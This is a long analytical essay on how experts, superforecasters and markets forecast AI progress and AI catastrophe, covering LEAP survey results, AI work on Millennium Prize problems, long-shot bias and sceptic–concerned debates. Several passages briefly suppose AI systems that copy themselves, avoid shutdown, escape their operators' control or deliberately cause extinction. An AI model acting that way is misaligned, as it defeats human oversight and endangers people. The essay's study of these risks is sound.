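The institute now collects forecasts about AI every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025) describes LEAP, a panel of 339 experts from industry, universities and policy. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) surveyed 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public between 18 August and 15 September 2025. One question was about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematical problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. The experts gave a 10 per cent chance that AI would solve one of the problems, or substantially help to solve one, by 2027, 20 per cent by 2030 and 60 per cent by 2040. The superforecasters and the public gave similar forecasts. The experts disagreed widely, and a quarter of them put the chance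 by 2030 at 50 per cent or more.

Many who gave low figures cited the base rate, since mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years. At that rate, the chance that someone solves another within five years, with or without AI, is

1 − *e*^(−5/25) ≈ 18%

Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who works on LEAP, used a different reference class. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, he notes that the problems are much older than the prizes, averaging about 100 years. The seven problems have therefore been open for a combined total of roughly 700 years, with one solution. At that rate, the chance that another of the remaining six will be solved within five years is only about 4 per cent.

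Mayland went beyond the base rate. The biggest influence on his forecast was an early 2025 statement by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that his company might be a year and a half from solving one of the problems. Mayland had to decide whether Hassabis was exaggerating. He also worried that he might overestimate how hard something is for a machine when it is hard for people. He gave AI a 40 per cent chance by 2030, twice the median for experts and superforecasters.

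On 8 September 2026, less than a year after the survey closed, OpenAI announced that about 10,000 AI agents had settled the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that describe how fluids flow. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that the agents found a case in which the equations "blow up". Three months earlier, *The million-dollar race to 'blow up' math's hardest equations* (Howlett, 2026) had described new results as a challenge to AI's promise in this area. In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven Millennium Prize problems. He had developed the proof with Anthropic's model Claude.

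On an ordinary reading of the question, the experts gave a 10 per cent probability to an event that happened within a year. A forecaster who said 50 per cent would have given it five times that probability, which is only a modest reason to trust that forecaster more.

Under the question's exact wording, however, 10 per cent was too high. LEAP counts a problem as solved only when the Clay institute says so, and the institute will not consider a solution until two years after its publication. MathWorld's *Millennium Prize Problems* records that the institute called the Navier–Stokes problem "apparently" settled in September but still listed it as active in late November. The 2027 question will therefore almost certainly resolve "no". Mayland, who had read the rules, gave 2 per cent for that date. The 2030 question could resolve either way, because the institute took about seven years to award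 the prize for the first problem.

Other forecasters answered similar questions before the result, and their figures varied with the wording. On the forecasting site Metaculus, isinlor (2020) asked whether AI would solve the next Millennium Prize Problem to be solved. Clearthis and Caracoa, in *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, set a deadline of July 2025. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) required the AI to work independently and the proof to appear in a peer-reviewed journal. *In what year will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?* was a play-money market.

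| Forecasters | What had to happen | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| clearthis and Caracoa's question | AI solves a problem before July 2025 | 1 per cent |
| LEAP experts | Clay declares a problem solved, with substantial help from AI, by 2027 | 10 per cent |
| LEAP experts | The same by 2030 | 20 per cent |
| Metaculus | An independent AI's proof appears in a journal before 2030 | 26.5 per cent |
| isinlor's question | AI solves the next problem, whenever that is | 38 per cent |
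| Play-money market | AI solves a problem between 2025 and 2029 | 55 per cent |

The forecasters who gave low figures mostly relied on base rates, on the prize rules or on doubts about whether current AI could produce new concepts. Some of those doubts may have begun as a sense that the idea was absurd, but we can't tell from their written reasons. The event's consequences gave them little reason to doubt it. Mathematicians told Brumfiel (2026), in *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, that they weren't learning much from the solution.

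### Revisions in 2026

The panel also underestimated progress in programming. In a survey that closed on 20 December 2025, the median expert expected the best AI to solve 14 per cent of the hard problems on a programming test in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent soon after the survey closed. But this was only five problems out of 15. A reader pointed out that four earlier models had together already solved three of those five, so the scores overstate the leap in ability.

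In spring 2026, LEAP repeated a question from the previous summer about how much AI would change society by 2040. The Forecasting Research Institute published the results that June in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Panelists answered on a scale devised by Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as the credit card, level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans.

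Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's average barely moved, from 7.18 to 7.25. Experts now gave a 24 per cent chance to level 9 and an 11 per cent chance to level 10, or about a one in three chance that AI would matter at least as much as agriculture within 14 years. People who strongly followed the consequence heuristic would not give figures this high, although a weaker version could still have lowered them.

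The same survey asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which LEAP defined as affordable AI that outperforms most professionals at nearly all non-physical work. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. The median date for that agreement, assuming it happens, was 2050. Together, these answers imply a roughly 40 per cent chance by 2050, far below the AI Futures Project's forecasts.

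One of the survey's shorter-range forecasts nearly came true before the survey closed. LEAP asked experts to forecast the longest software task, measured by the time a human expert would need, that AI would be able to complete with 80 per cent success by the end of 2026. Their median forecast was 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, METR estimated the figure for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

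Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, AI experts did somewhat better, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) seems to contradict this, since only one of the five prominent predictions settled by September came true. The failures included Elon Musk's forecast that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.

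These two assessments differ partly because they treat late successes differently. Todd thinks that when company leaders promised something within six months, people would have done well to expect it within six to 18. By that standard, a prediction that comes true a year late is slightly optimistic, but the Ledger counts it as a miss. The Ledger also selects the most prominent predictions, and its sample of five is too small to establish a rate.

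### What forecasters think they are answering

One of LEAP's best-known results caused a dispute about what the panel had predicted. The organisers described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to the end of 2030, then asked what percentage of panelists would, at that time, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. The experts' average answers were 28 per cent for slow and 23 per cent for rapid, and the institute at first presented these figures as the probabilities of the scenarios.

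Readers objected that a share of the panel is not a probability. Someone who expects 30 per cent of panelists to choose "slow" should answer 30, whether they are 51 or 99 per cent sure. A pollster who expects a candidate to win 55 per cent of the vote may give that candidate a 90 per cent chance of victory. In December 2025 the institute reworded its report to describe the figures as shares of the panel. The later question about AGI avoids the problem because it asks for the chance that more than half the panel will agree.

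Critics also thought the slow scenario was too fast. In it, AI could handle about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and panelists who expected less had no slower option. One of the report's authors replied that these panelists could still choose "slow" as the best match. This is a fair defence of the question, but it means that a vote for slow progress may come from someone who expects almost none.

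The format in which people give a probability can greatly change their answer. In a survey that the institute published in 2023, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5 per cent among people who answered with a percentage. When the institute asked for odds of "1 in X" and gave examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million. The first figure is 750,000 times the second. Most respondents evidently had no settled probability in mind, so neither figure can reliably measure how the size of a catastrophe affects people's beliefs.

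A dramatic event can also fall outside the terms of a forecasting question, so that the score does not reflect it. In May and June 2026, LEAP asked when the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median forecast was an even chance by 2030. On 12 June, shortly after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreigners' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* explains that this did not count because Anthropic had already released the models.

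### Small and large disasters

That survey also allows a rough test of how panelists adjust for the size of an event. LEAP asked for the chance that, by the end of 2050, AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. The median forecast was 62 per cent among experts, 70 per cent among superforecasters and 35 per cent among the public. For an AI catastrophe that killed more than 10 per cent of the world's population, the median expert's forecast for 2050 was 1 per cent if AI progressed slowly up to 2030 and 5 per cent if it progressed rapidly.

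A tenth of the world's population is about 800 million people, or 16 million times the smaller death toll. Someone who started at 62 per cent and halved the probability each time the number of deaths doubled would end up at about 1 in 26 million. The experts' answers were hundreds of thousands of times higher, so the experts did not follow the strict form of the consequence heuristic. They may still have discounted the larger event too much or too little. Nobody can score these forecasts yet, and there is no record of AI disasters of different sizes from which to estimate how steeply the probability should fall as the death toll rises.

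### Betting that nothing happens

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Traders often read a price of 8 cents as a probability of 8 per cent. The simplest way to bet that "nothing ever happens" is to buy "no" on every question about a dramatic event.

People sometimes defend this rule by pointing out that most questions resolve "no". But that share depends on how a site divides up its questions. If 20 football teams compete for a title and a site opens a market on each, 19 of the markets will resolve "no", although one team was always going to win. A bettor makes money only if "no" is too cheap. If "yes" costs *y* and the event's true probability is *q*, the average profit from buying "no" is

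(1 − *q*) − (1 − *y*) = *y* − *q*

Suppose "yes" costs 8 cents and the true probability is 5 per cent. The bettor pays 92 cents for "no", gains 8 cents 19 times out of 20, and loses 92 cents the other time. The average profit is 3 cents a bet. If the true probability is 8 per cent, the bettor breaks even on average but still has about a 19 per cent chance of winning 20 independent bets in a row.

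There is good evidence from horse racing that bettors overpay for long shots. Erik Snowberg and Justin Wolfers reported in 2010 that people who backed American racehorses at odds of 100 to 1 or longer lost about 61 per cent of their stakes, while people who always backed the favourite lost about 5.5 per cent. This is the reverse of dismissing unlikely events too readily. But some people enjoy betting on outsiders, and a win by a 100-to-1 horse has little effect on the world, so the finding may not apply to forecasts of war or new technology.

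Long shots can also stay overpriced when nobody is mistaken about the odds. Suppose "yes" on a bizarre event costs 3 cents, and the market closes in a year. A trader who is certain the event will not happen can buy "no" for 97 cents and collect $1, a return of about 3.1 per cent. If a savings account pays 4 per cent, the trader would earn more there, so the price can stay at 3 cents. Unless a site pays interest on stakes, a low price for a distant event is a poor estimate of its probability. The price in a market on human extinction is an even worse estimate, because nobody who bought "yes" could collect.

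A bettor who knew how to correct the price of long shots would forecast better than the market. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, looked for people or AI systems that could do this on ForecastBench, a continuing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Of the forecasters who had answered enough resolved market questions, 442 scored worse than the market price the test had shown them. After allowing for the number of comparisons, Dominus found none that reliably beat it. This makes large, easy profits from always betting on "no" less likely, at least on those questions. But a small bias in long-shot prices could go unnoticed, because scores barely separate a forecast of 1 per cent from one of 3 per cent.

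Traders also choose which questions get attention. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) complains that markets cover only a small sample of general-interest questions and that people exploit the fine print. A change that nobody thought of in time never gets a market, so records of resolved questions omit the surprises that would be the strongest evidence against the "nothing ever happens" rule. They also omit many strange predictions that failed before anyone wrote a question about them.

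Alexander reports that specialised AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions. Researchers could use them to forecast the answers to thousands of questions, including obscure ones, far more cheaply than by hiring people. The researchers would still have to wait for the outcomes, and they don't yet know how much accuracy these systems lose on less conventional questions.

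## Why the claim that AI could destroy the world sets off both reactions

An AI catastrophe would be both strange and as large as an event can be, so people may doubt it for either reason. Its size sets off the consequence heuristic, while its lack of precedent and resemblance to science fiction set off the absurdity heuristic. Two other things, unrelated to size or strangeness, give a doubtful listener more reason to stop listening. The argument for the danger takes many steps to explain, and some of the people who make it would gain money or influence if others believed them.

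### Eight reasons to stop listening

In *A list of good heuristics that the case for AI x-risk fails* (2019), the machine-learning researcher David Krueger collected common reasons for dismissing existential risk ("x-risk") from AI. He wrote it from the perspective of someone who had heard little about the subject. He thought colleagues who ignored the subject had a point, because hearing an argument out takes time, and this one fails so many useful tests that it can look at first like a flat-earth theory.

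Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who wrote a newsletter on the field, then named six of the eight that made him more sceptical even though he knew the arguments.

| Reason for doubt | What it responds to | Among Shah's six? |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme predictions are usually wrong | Size | Yes |
| The idea comes from science fiction | Strangeness | No |
| The AI systems I train are stupid | Strangeness | Yes |
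| People who predict disaster from new technology have a poor record | Past forecasts | Yes |
| Nobody can explain how it would happen | Missing evidence | Yes |
| Nobody can test it | Missing evidence | Yes |
| It is too far off to study usefully | Distance in time | Yes |
| Only outsiders believe it | Who makes the claim | No |

Only one of the eight entries is the consequence heuristic, and two are forms of the absurdity heuristic. Readers complained that some entries were caricatures. Krueger knew, for example, that several AI experts were already worried. One reader found the complaint about testing partly valid, because researchers work better when they quickly find out whether they are right, and the lack of such feedback had kept this reader out of the field for years. But a rule of trusting only tested claims is useless for judging a warning of disaster, because testing the warning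 would mean waiting to see whether the disaster happens.

Shah's six reasons also overlap. Three of them hold because in 2019 nobody had built anything like the machines that people feared. This is why nobody could test the claim, why it did not match researchers' experience, and why it seemed far off. Six independent reasons that each halved the odds would together divide them by 64, but if three of the six are really one reason, the odds would be divided by only 16.

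Some of the reasons for doubt are also out of date. Krueger's imagined sceptic calls AI systems "dumb as doorknobs", but some now prove new theorems. Hubinger's warning comes from inside a leading AI company, so outsiders are no longer the only people who believe in the danger. But past prophets of doom still have a poor record, and a system can be brilliant at mathematics without threatening its users.

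### Making an argument out of "it is ridiculous"

A 2023 essay, *Formalizing the “AI x-risk is unlikely because it is ridiculous” argument*, tries to turn the gut reaction into a set of reasons. A sceptic called Bob answers an advocate called Alice by pointing out that the total value of what people consume has tended to rise for 12,000 years despite many disasters. Extinction would end this trend, so he takes the trend as evidence against extinction. Alice may have good technical reasons to expect a catastrophe, but even very good theories are often wrong. If hers is wrong, Bob can go back to relying on the trend.

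Critics turned the trend against Bob. The curve in the essay describes growth that keeps getting faster, and it has no value from 2047 onwards. A simple curve of this kind is

output = *C*/(2047 − year)

where *C* is a constant. Under this formula output doubles between 2027 and 2037, doubles again by 2042, and in 2047 requires dividing by zero. Real output cannot become infinite, so the pattern has to break before then, and the curve gives no hint of what will follow. The essay concedes this in a footnote. Another critic noted that the graph measures production and not people. Vast machines making things that no human wants would continue the line just as well.

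Bob's argument about science fiction is cleverer. People usually hear about an idea because it is good or because it makes entertaining science fiction. Suppose 100 of 1,000 ideas are good, and a tenth of both the good and the bad ones appear in science fiction. Bob hears about all 100 good ideas and the 90 bad ones from science fiction. Every idea he hears from outside science fiction is therefore good, compared with only 10 of the 100 from science fiction.

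Bob is right to trust the science-fiction ideas less than the others he hears. But 10 per cent of them are good, the same share as among all 1,000 ideas, so a science-fiction idea is no worse than average. Bob just can't count having heard of it as evidence in its favour. One critic similarly argued that if writers choose ideas because they look cool, and looking cool has nothing to do with coming true, Bob should not change his estimate at all. If researchers raise the same idea after studying it, Bob has a separate reason to consider it.

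Bob also suspects Alice's motives, since she might gain status or donations if he believed her. The essay mentions the AI researcher Timnit Gebru's theory that fear of extinction helps AI companies by encouraging investment. These are reasons to check Alice's claims carefully, but people who sell AI also have a motive to call it safe.

The essay's author still found the case for danger at least as strong as the case against it. Under Yudkowsky's account of AI, the author thought catastrophe about 99 per cent likely, but lowered this to about 60 per cent to allow for the ways theories fail. General distrust of clever arguments can therefore lower a probability a lot without bringing it near zero. One reader thought such heuristics were useful for deciding whether to examine the technical arguments, but should mostly stop counting once someone had examined those arguments. The author replied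 that Marxist arguments for the collapse of capitalism had probably seemed strong too.

### Eight weeks of argument

If sceptics were only reacting to how the claim sounds, a long discussion with people who take it seriously ought to move them. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) reports the results of a test of this that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023. The institute recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI, mostly on the recommendation of staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. It chose people who disagreed, so the gap between the groups does not show how common either view is.

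Participants considered whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning either extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million or world output below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. The sceptics read Karnofsky's essays on the most important century. Every two weeks, each participant had a call with someone from the other side in which they tried to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

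| | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned group | 25 per cent | 20 per cent | 2.4 to 55 per cent |
| Sceptics | 0.10 per cent | 0.12 per cent | 0.0001 to 2 per cent |

The discussion contributed little even to this small convergence. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts, three said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take notice of AI after the release of GPT-4. Each side could state the other's main arguments accurately, so misunderstanding does not explain the remaining gap well.

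The participants also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and might narrow their disagreement. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would conclude that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The median sceptic gave this a 1 per cent chance and, if it happened, would raise their forecast of an AI catastrophe from 0.1 to 1 per cent. The median concerned participant gave it a 25 per cent chance and, if it did not happen, would lower their forecast of a catastrophe from 25 to about 23 per cent. For a typical pair of opponents, learning the answer would close only about 5 per cent of the gap between their forecasts.

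Each side also distrusted the other's authorities. If several well-known safety researchers halved their estimates of the danger, the concerned group would worry much less, but seven of the nine sceptics who answered that question would not change their forecasts.

### Which claim is extraordinary

Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The sceptics thought it was the claim that AI would kill everyone, because humanity had already survived for hundreds of thousands of years. The concerned group thought it was the claim that people would go on living safely beside something cleverer than themselves, and pointed out that many large mammals had died out after humans arrived on their continents.

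One participant called the two approaches "default-success" and "default-failure". Sceptics list what must go wrong for humanity to die, while those who are concerned list what must go right for it to live. If catastrophe requires five things to go wrong, each with a 30 per cent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of catastrophe is 0.3^5, or about 0.24 per cent. If survival instead requires five things to go right, each with an 80 per cent chance, the chance of survival is 0.8^5, or about 33 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe is 67 per cent. Sagan's saying is no help in choosing between the lists, because the choice depends on how AI will behave and how people will respond to it.

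Rosenberg and colleagues describe the sceptics as somewhat anchored on the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, which is a mild form of the consequence heuristic. The heuristic also appears in the forecasts of economic growth. The concerned group's median forecast was a 43 per cent chance that world output would grow by more than 15 per cent in some year before 2070, while the sceptics' median was 2 per cent. The highest forecast among the sceptics was below the lowest in the concerned group.

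But the sceptics did expect some large changes. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would exceed human thinking in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant fields by 2100 was 90 per cent, slightly above the concerned group's 88. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic said 2450 and three of the 11 sceptics said never. To explain the long delay, the sceptics said many important tasks would still need people, robots would lag behind, and people might decide not to use powerful AI widely.

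The researchers also asked about a wider set of harms, which included the loss of half the population or a collapse in well-being as well as extinction. The medians were:

| When AI first causes one of these harms | Concerned group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35 per cent | 7.6 per cent |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3 per cent | 12 per cent |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1 per cent | 20 per cent |
| At any time in the 1,000 years | 40 per cent | 30 per cent |

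The rows do not add up exactly because each is a separate median. People who gave these answers evidently did not think it absurd that AI could do enormous harm. Much of their disagreement with the other group was about how soon that could happen. One sceptic said that his view of the risk would be substantially different for the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century. Another wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

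Speed does not explain the whole disagreement. Both groups expected powerful AI by 2100, but the concerned group's median probability that AI would deliberately cause human extinction by then was 12 per cent, while the sceptics' was 0.02 per cent. The sceptics saw no strong reason why AI would adopt goals that required killing people, and they thought that killing everyone would be very hard. When the researchers asked instead about the death of 60 per cent of humanity, the sceptics' median rose to 1 per cent and the concerned group's to 32 per cent. The sceptics may have raised their figure because the smaller catastrophe felt less extreme, but it would also be easier to cause.

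The more worried forecasters have been closer to right about how fast AI's abilities would improve. In the 2022 tournament that the sceptics came from, superforecasters expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and experts expected it in 2030, but it happened in 2025. This is a reason to give less weight to the sceptics' dates, but it is much weaker evidence about what goals a powerful system would have.

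### When the gut catches up late

A person can accept an argument and still not feel that its conclusion is real. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who has written at length on AI risk, described this in 2023. When he first heard about the danger ten years earlier, he laughed and asked whether it was like the film *I, Robot*. Later he found the argument strong but could not picture what it described. He associated nuclear war with charred cities but AI with "nano-bots", which he was not good at imagining. When he asked someone at the institute where he worked how to imagine an AI killing people, the person suggested "whirling knives".

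Carlsmith used to treat his lack of fear as evidence that something was wrong with the argument. He came to trust it less, partly because it kept weakening when things he had already predicted happened. In a 2023 paper, researchers put 25 AI characters into a simulated town, where the characters organised a Valentine's Day party. The paper made Carlsmith feel that he might be living in a simulation, even though he had fully expected somebody to build such a thing. If a gut feeling changes when an expected event happens, it did not reflect information the person already had.

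Probability theory limits how often this should happen. A person's probability today should equal the average of the probabilities they expect to hold later. Suppose someone at probability *p* thinks there is a chance *q* that they will one day reach *x* times *p*. That possibility alone contributes *q* × *xp* to the average, which cannot exceed *p*, so

*q* ≤ 1/*x*

Someone who gives an AI catastrophe a 0.1 per cent chance should therefore see at most a 1 in 100 chance of later raising that forecast to 10 per cent. If they also think that a convincing scientific paper would raise it to 10 per cent, and that there is a 20 per cent chance of such a paper, their figures are inconsistent, and their forecast should already be 2 per cent or more. The median sceptic in the adversarial collaboration passes this test, because they gave only a 1 per cent chance to a finding that would multiply their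 forecast by ten.

Carlsmith found the same kind of mistake in his own work. In a 2021 report he put the chance of catastrophe by 2070 at 5 per cent and the chance of someone building the relevant kind of AI by then at 65 per cent. If a catastrophe required such AI, the chance of one once the AI existed would be 5/65, or about 8 per cent. He realised that if he were facing such a machine, he would be far more frightened than an 8 per cent risk would warrant, and he soon more than doubled his estimate.

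People can expect to become more worried without breaking the rule. Carlsmith borrows an example from Katja Grace, who founded AI Impacts. A boat is on a river that has an 80 per cent chance of a waterfall ahead, and any waterfall has a 10 per cent chance of being big enough to kill the passengers, so their risk of death is 8 per cent. If there is no waterfall, they will see a sign a mile before the place where it would have been. They will probably see no sign, and their risk will then rise to 10 per cent. Likewise, someone who thinks that powerful AI is likely but probably safe should expect to grow a little more worried as it approaches.

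Fear felt close up can also mislead. People with a phobia of flying think a crash is much more likely once they are on the plane, and they would be wrong to adopt that estimate in advance. Carlsmith trusts his future self's judgement about AI because he will have seen more of it by then. That is reasonable if the new fear comes from learning what the systems can do, but not if it comes only from a vivid demonstration.

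### Fears that nobody can settle

People may be slow to feel that a danger is real, but when they reason about it explicitly, they can also be slow to dismiss it. In *We should expect to worry more about speculative risks*, the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel points out that people tend to stay worried about the dangers that are hardest to analyse. Suppose someone hears of several threats to humanity and gives each a 10 per cent chance of being a major one. Good evidence will rule out most of the threats that can be studied well, as it did with the overpopulation scare of the 1960s and 1970s, but the estimate for the others will stay at 10 per cent.

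Garfinkel compares this to two slot machines, each with a 10 per cent chance of being the kind that pays. The player cannot see the payouts but can look up the first machine's model number, and will probably learn that it never pays. The second machine has no markings, so the player still gives it a 10 per cent chance and should then prefer it. Likewise, people can reasonably worry more about AI than about climate change, even though their worry will probably seem excessive once the facts are clear. Climate scientists can work from tested models and past temperature changes. Garfinkel thought that people who study the danger from AI had mainly rough analogies, vague concepts such as "intelligence", and systems that would probably be very different from later ones.

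One reader objected that 10 per cent was too high a starting estimate. If investigation would lower the probability to 1 per cent for 99 of every 100 such scares and raise it to 100 per cent for the remaining one, the starting estimate should be about 2 per cent. Garfinkel answered that he meant only the handful of most plausible dangers, and that he would start most others, such as the collapse of honeybees, below 1 per cent.

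The starting point matters so much because the evidence cannot move anyone far from it. Some worried people ask how the world would look different if AI were *not* going to kill everyone. Garfinkel thinks they start near 50 per cent and wait for evidence to lower their estimate, whereas he starts low and waits for arguments to raise his. On his account, people can worry for years without being irrational, but their continued worry is little evidence that they are right. The same holds for sceptics who have stayed at 0.1 per cent.

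### Does not knowing mean it will be fine?

The economist Tyler Cowen drew a more relaxed conclusion from the same ignorance. In *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), a post on his blog Marginal Revolution, he argued that Americans had lived most of their lives without radical technological change and that AI was about to end this. He was therefore not using the consequence heuristic. He argued that nobody foresaw what the printing press or fossil fuels would bring, so nobody can foresee what AI will bring, and extinction is only one "distant possibility" among many. He also thought that people who keep arguing about the future talk themselves into pessimism, because it is easier to describe how everything could be destroyed than how it would hold together. He wanted society to "take the plunge" with AI.

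Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* that complete uncertainty about an outcome is no reason to expect a good one. If astronomers saw an alien starship 100 miles long approaching the Earth, people would not know what to expect, but they would not conclude that it was safe. Killing everyone might be only one of a hundred things the aliens could want, but that would not make its probability 1 per cent, because the possibilities need not be equally likely or equally specific. Base rates do not help either, because the answer depends on the comparison. None of about a hundred major inventions has killed humanity, but in Alexander's telling, each of about a dozen more intelligent human species wiped out the one before it.

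Alexander put the chance of extinction from AI at 33 per cent and asked for Cowen's estimate. He also wrote that someone who knows nothing about a statement should give it a 50 per cent chance of being true. But the result of that rule depends on how the possibilities are divided, which is the weakness he found in the list of alien motives. "AI kills everyone" gets 50 per cent if the only alternative is that it does not, but a third if the alternatives are that AI makes life better and that it makes life worse. Alexander is right that ignorance does not justify a low estimate, but the same is true of a high one.

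Researchers at CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, suggest showing how much is unknown. CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* uses the example of a die with a star on the one side you can see and possibly on some of the hidden sides. If up to four sides in all could have a star, the chance of rolling one is between 1/6 and 4/6. Giving a range like this for AI risk is more honest than giving a single figure. But a government can't work out what to do from a range of 0.1 to 20 per cent alone, and people still have to decide who sets its two ends.

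Cowen's remark about pessimism is more convincing than his conclusion. The imagination experiments support the remark, but the same bias would also affect people who spend years picturing how AI will cure diseases.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, answers the objection that nobody can foresee such things by distinguishing easy predictions from hard ones. Anyone can predict that a strong chess program will beat an amateur, even though nobody can predict its moves. They argue that people can likewise know that a machine far cleverer than humanity would defeat humanity, without knowing how. They also recall that sceptics dismissed flying machines and Moon rockets because nobody had built one.

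The chess example is a good reply to people who won't believe in the danger until someone describes every step. It works because the program is trying to beat the amateur. Many sceptics doubt that a powerful AI would have aims that conflict with human survival, and the example assumes that it would. The flying machines are a weaker reply because of the selection that Aird described.

### Doubts that do not rest on absurdity

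Many critics attack particular steps in the argument. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) sets out the usual case step by step and lists gaps in it. The first step is that superhuman AI systems will probably pursue goals, because such systems would be economically valuable and because training may produce them by accident. One gap is that a system might be useful while pursuing goals only weakly, in which case the later steps would not follow. Sceptics in the adversarial collaboration added that deceiving or attacking people uses resources and is risky for a machine too, and that systems trained on human writing might learn human values from it. The concerned group replied to the last point that a system can imitate people in training and still behave differently in new situations.

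Others think people are worrying about the wrong risk. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) argued from the history of technology that the greatest risks come from the people who control it. Someone can accept this claim about priorities and still give extinction a probability that would be unacceptably high for a plane crash.

In November 2026 Narayanan, writing with Sayash Kapoor and Rishi Bommasani, called AI transformative and expected it to keep improving quickly. But they argued that its effects will arrive only as fast as people and organisations change. They saw a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks with checkable answers and how well it does on open-ended ones. They took seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research, but did not assume that this leads to superintelligence. They want institutions to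 reform and society to become more resilient.

Like the sceptics of 2023, they mainly doubt the speed of change, but they give a mechanism for the delay. This is much better than a general feeling that the world does not change so fast, because people can check whether firms and governments are slow to adopt AI. The mechanism applies best to benefits. A hospital has to reorganise its work before AI can improve it, but a criminal using AI, or a system that escaped its operators' control, would not have to wait for anybody to reorganise.

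Some doubters admit that they begin from instinct. In *AI Doomerism as Science Fiction*, Hanania writes that he always found the arguments for doom somewhat compelling but instinctively wrong. He adds that this could be motivated reasoning, since he did not want to give up his other subjects for a narrow technical one. He asks readers to judge the sceptics' arguments by their total weight rather than their average quality. That is fair, because an argument with many steps fails if any step does. If eight independent objections each had a 20 per cent chance of being fatal, the chance that at least one was fatal would be 83 per cent. But many of the objections depend on the same guess about what goals AI would have, so they are not independent. Even if they were, the argument would have a 17 per cent chance of surviving all eight, which is still very high for extinction.

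### How many people find the claim absurd

The audience that laughed at Wennerberg's question was probably not typical. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll reported by Our World in Data, 73 per cent of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that AI could threaten human survival. In an AP-NORC poll the following month, 64 per cent thought AI was developing too fast and 8 per cent too slowly. Alexander's reply to Cowen cites a survey by Grace suggesting that even the median AI researcher put the chance of extinction at between 5 and 10 per cent.

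People can be concerned about something without thinking it likely. In the study by Coleman and colleagues, the median American gave extinction from any cause a 5 per cent chance this century, and someone who believes that can sensibly say they are very concerned. Polls about human survival also prompt people to think about it, and some of them may not have done so before or since. Still, few people would say they were concerned about something they found ridiculous, the way most people find the little blue man ridiculous.

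These answers are poor evidence about the danger itself, because most of the people polled know no more about AI than the people who laugh. But they are evidence against one common reason for laughing, the belief that everybody else finds the idea silly too.
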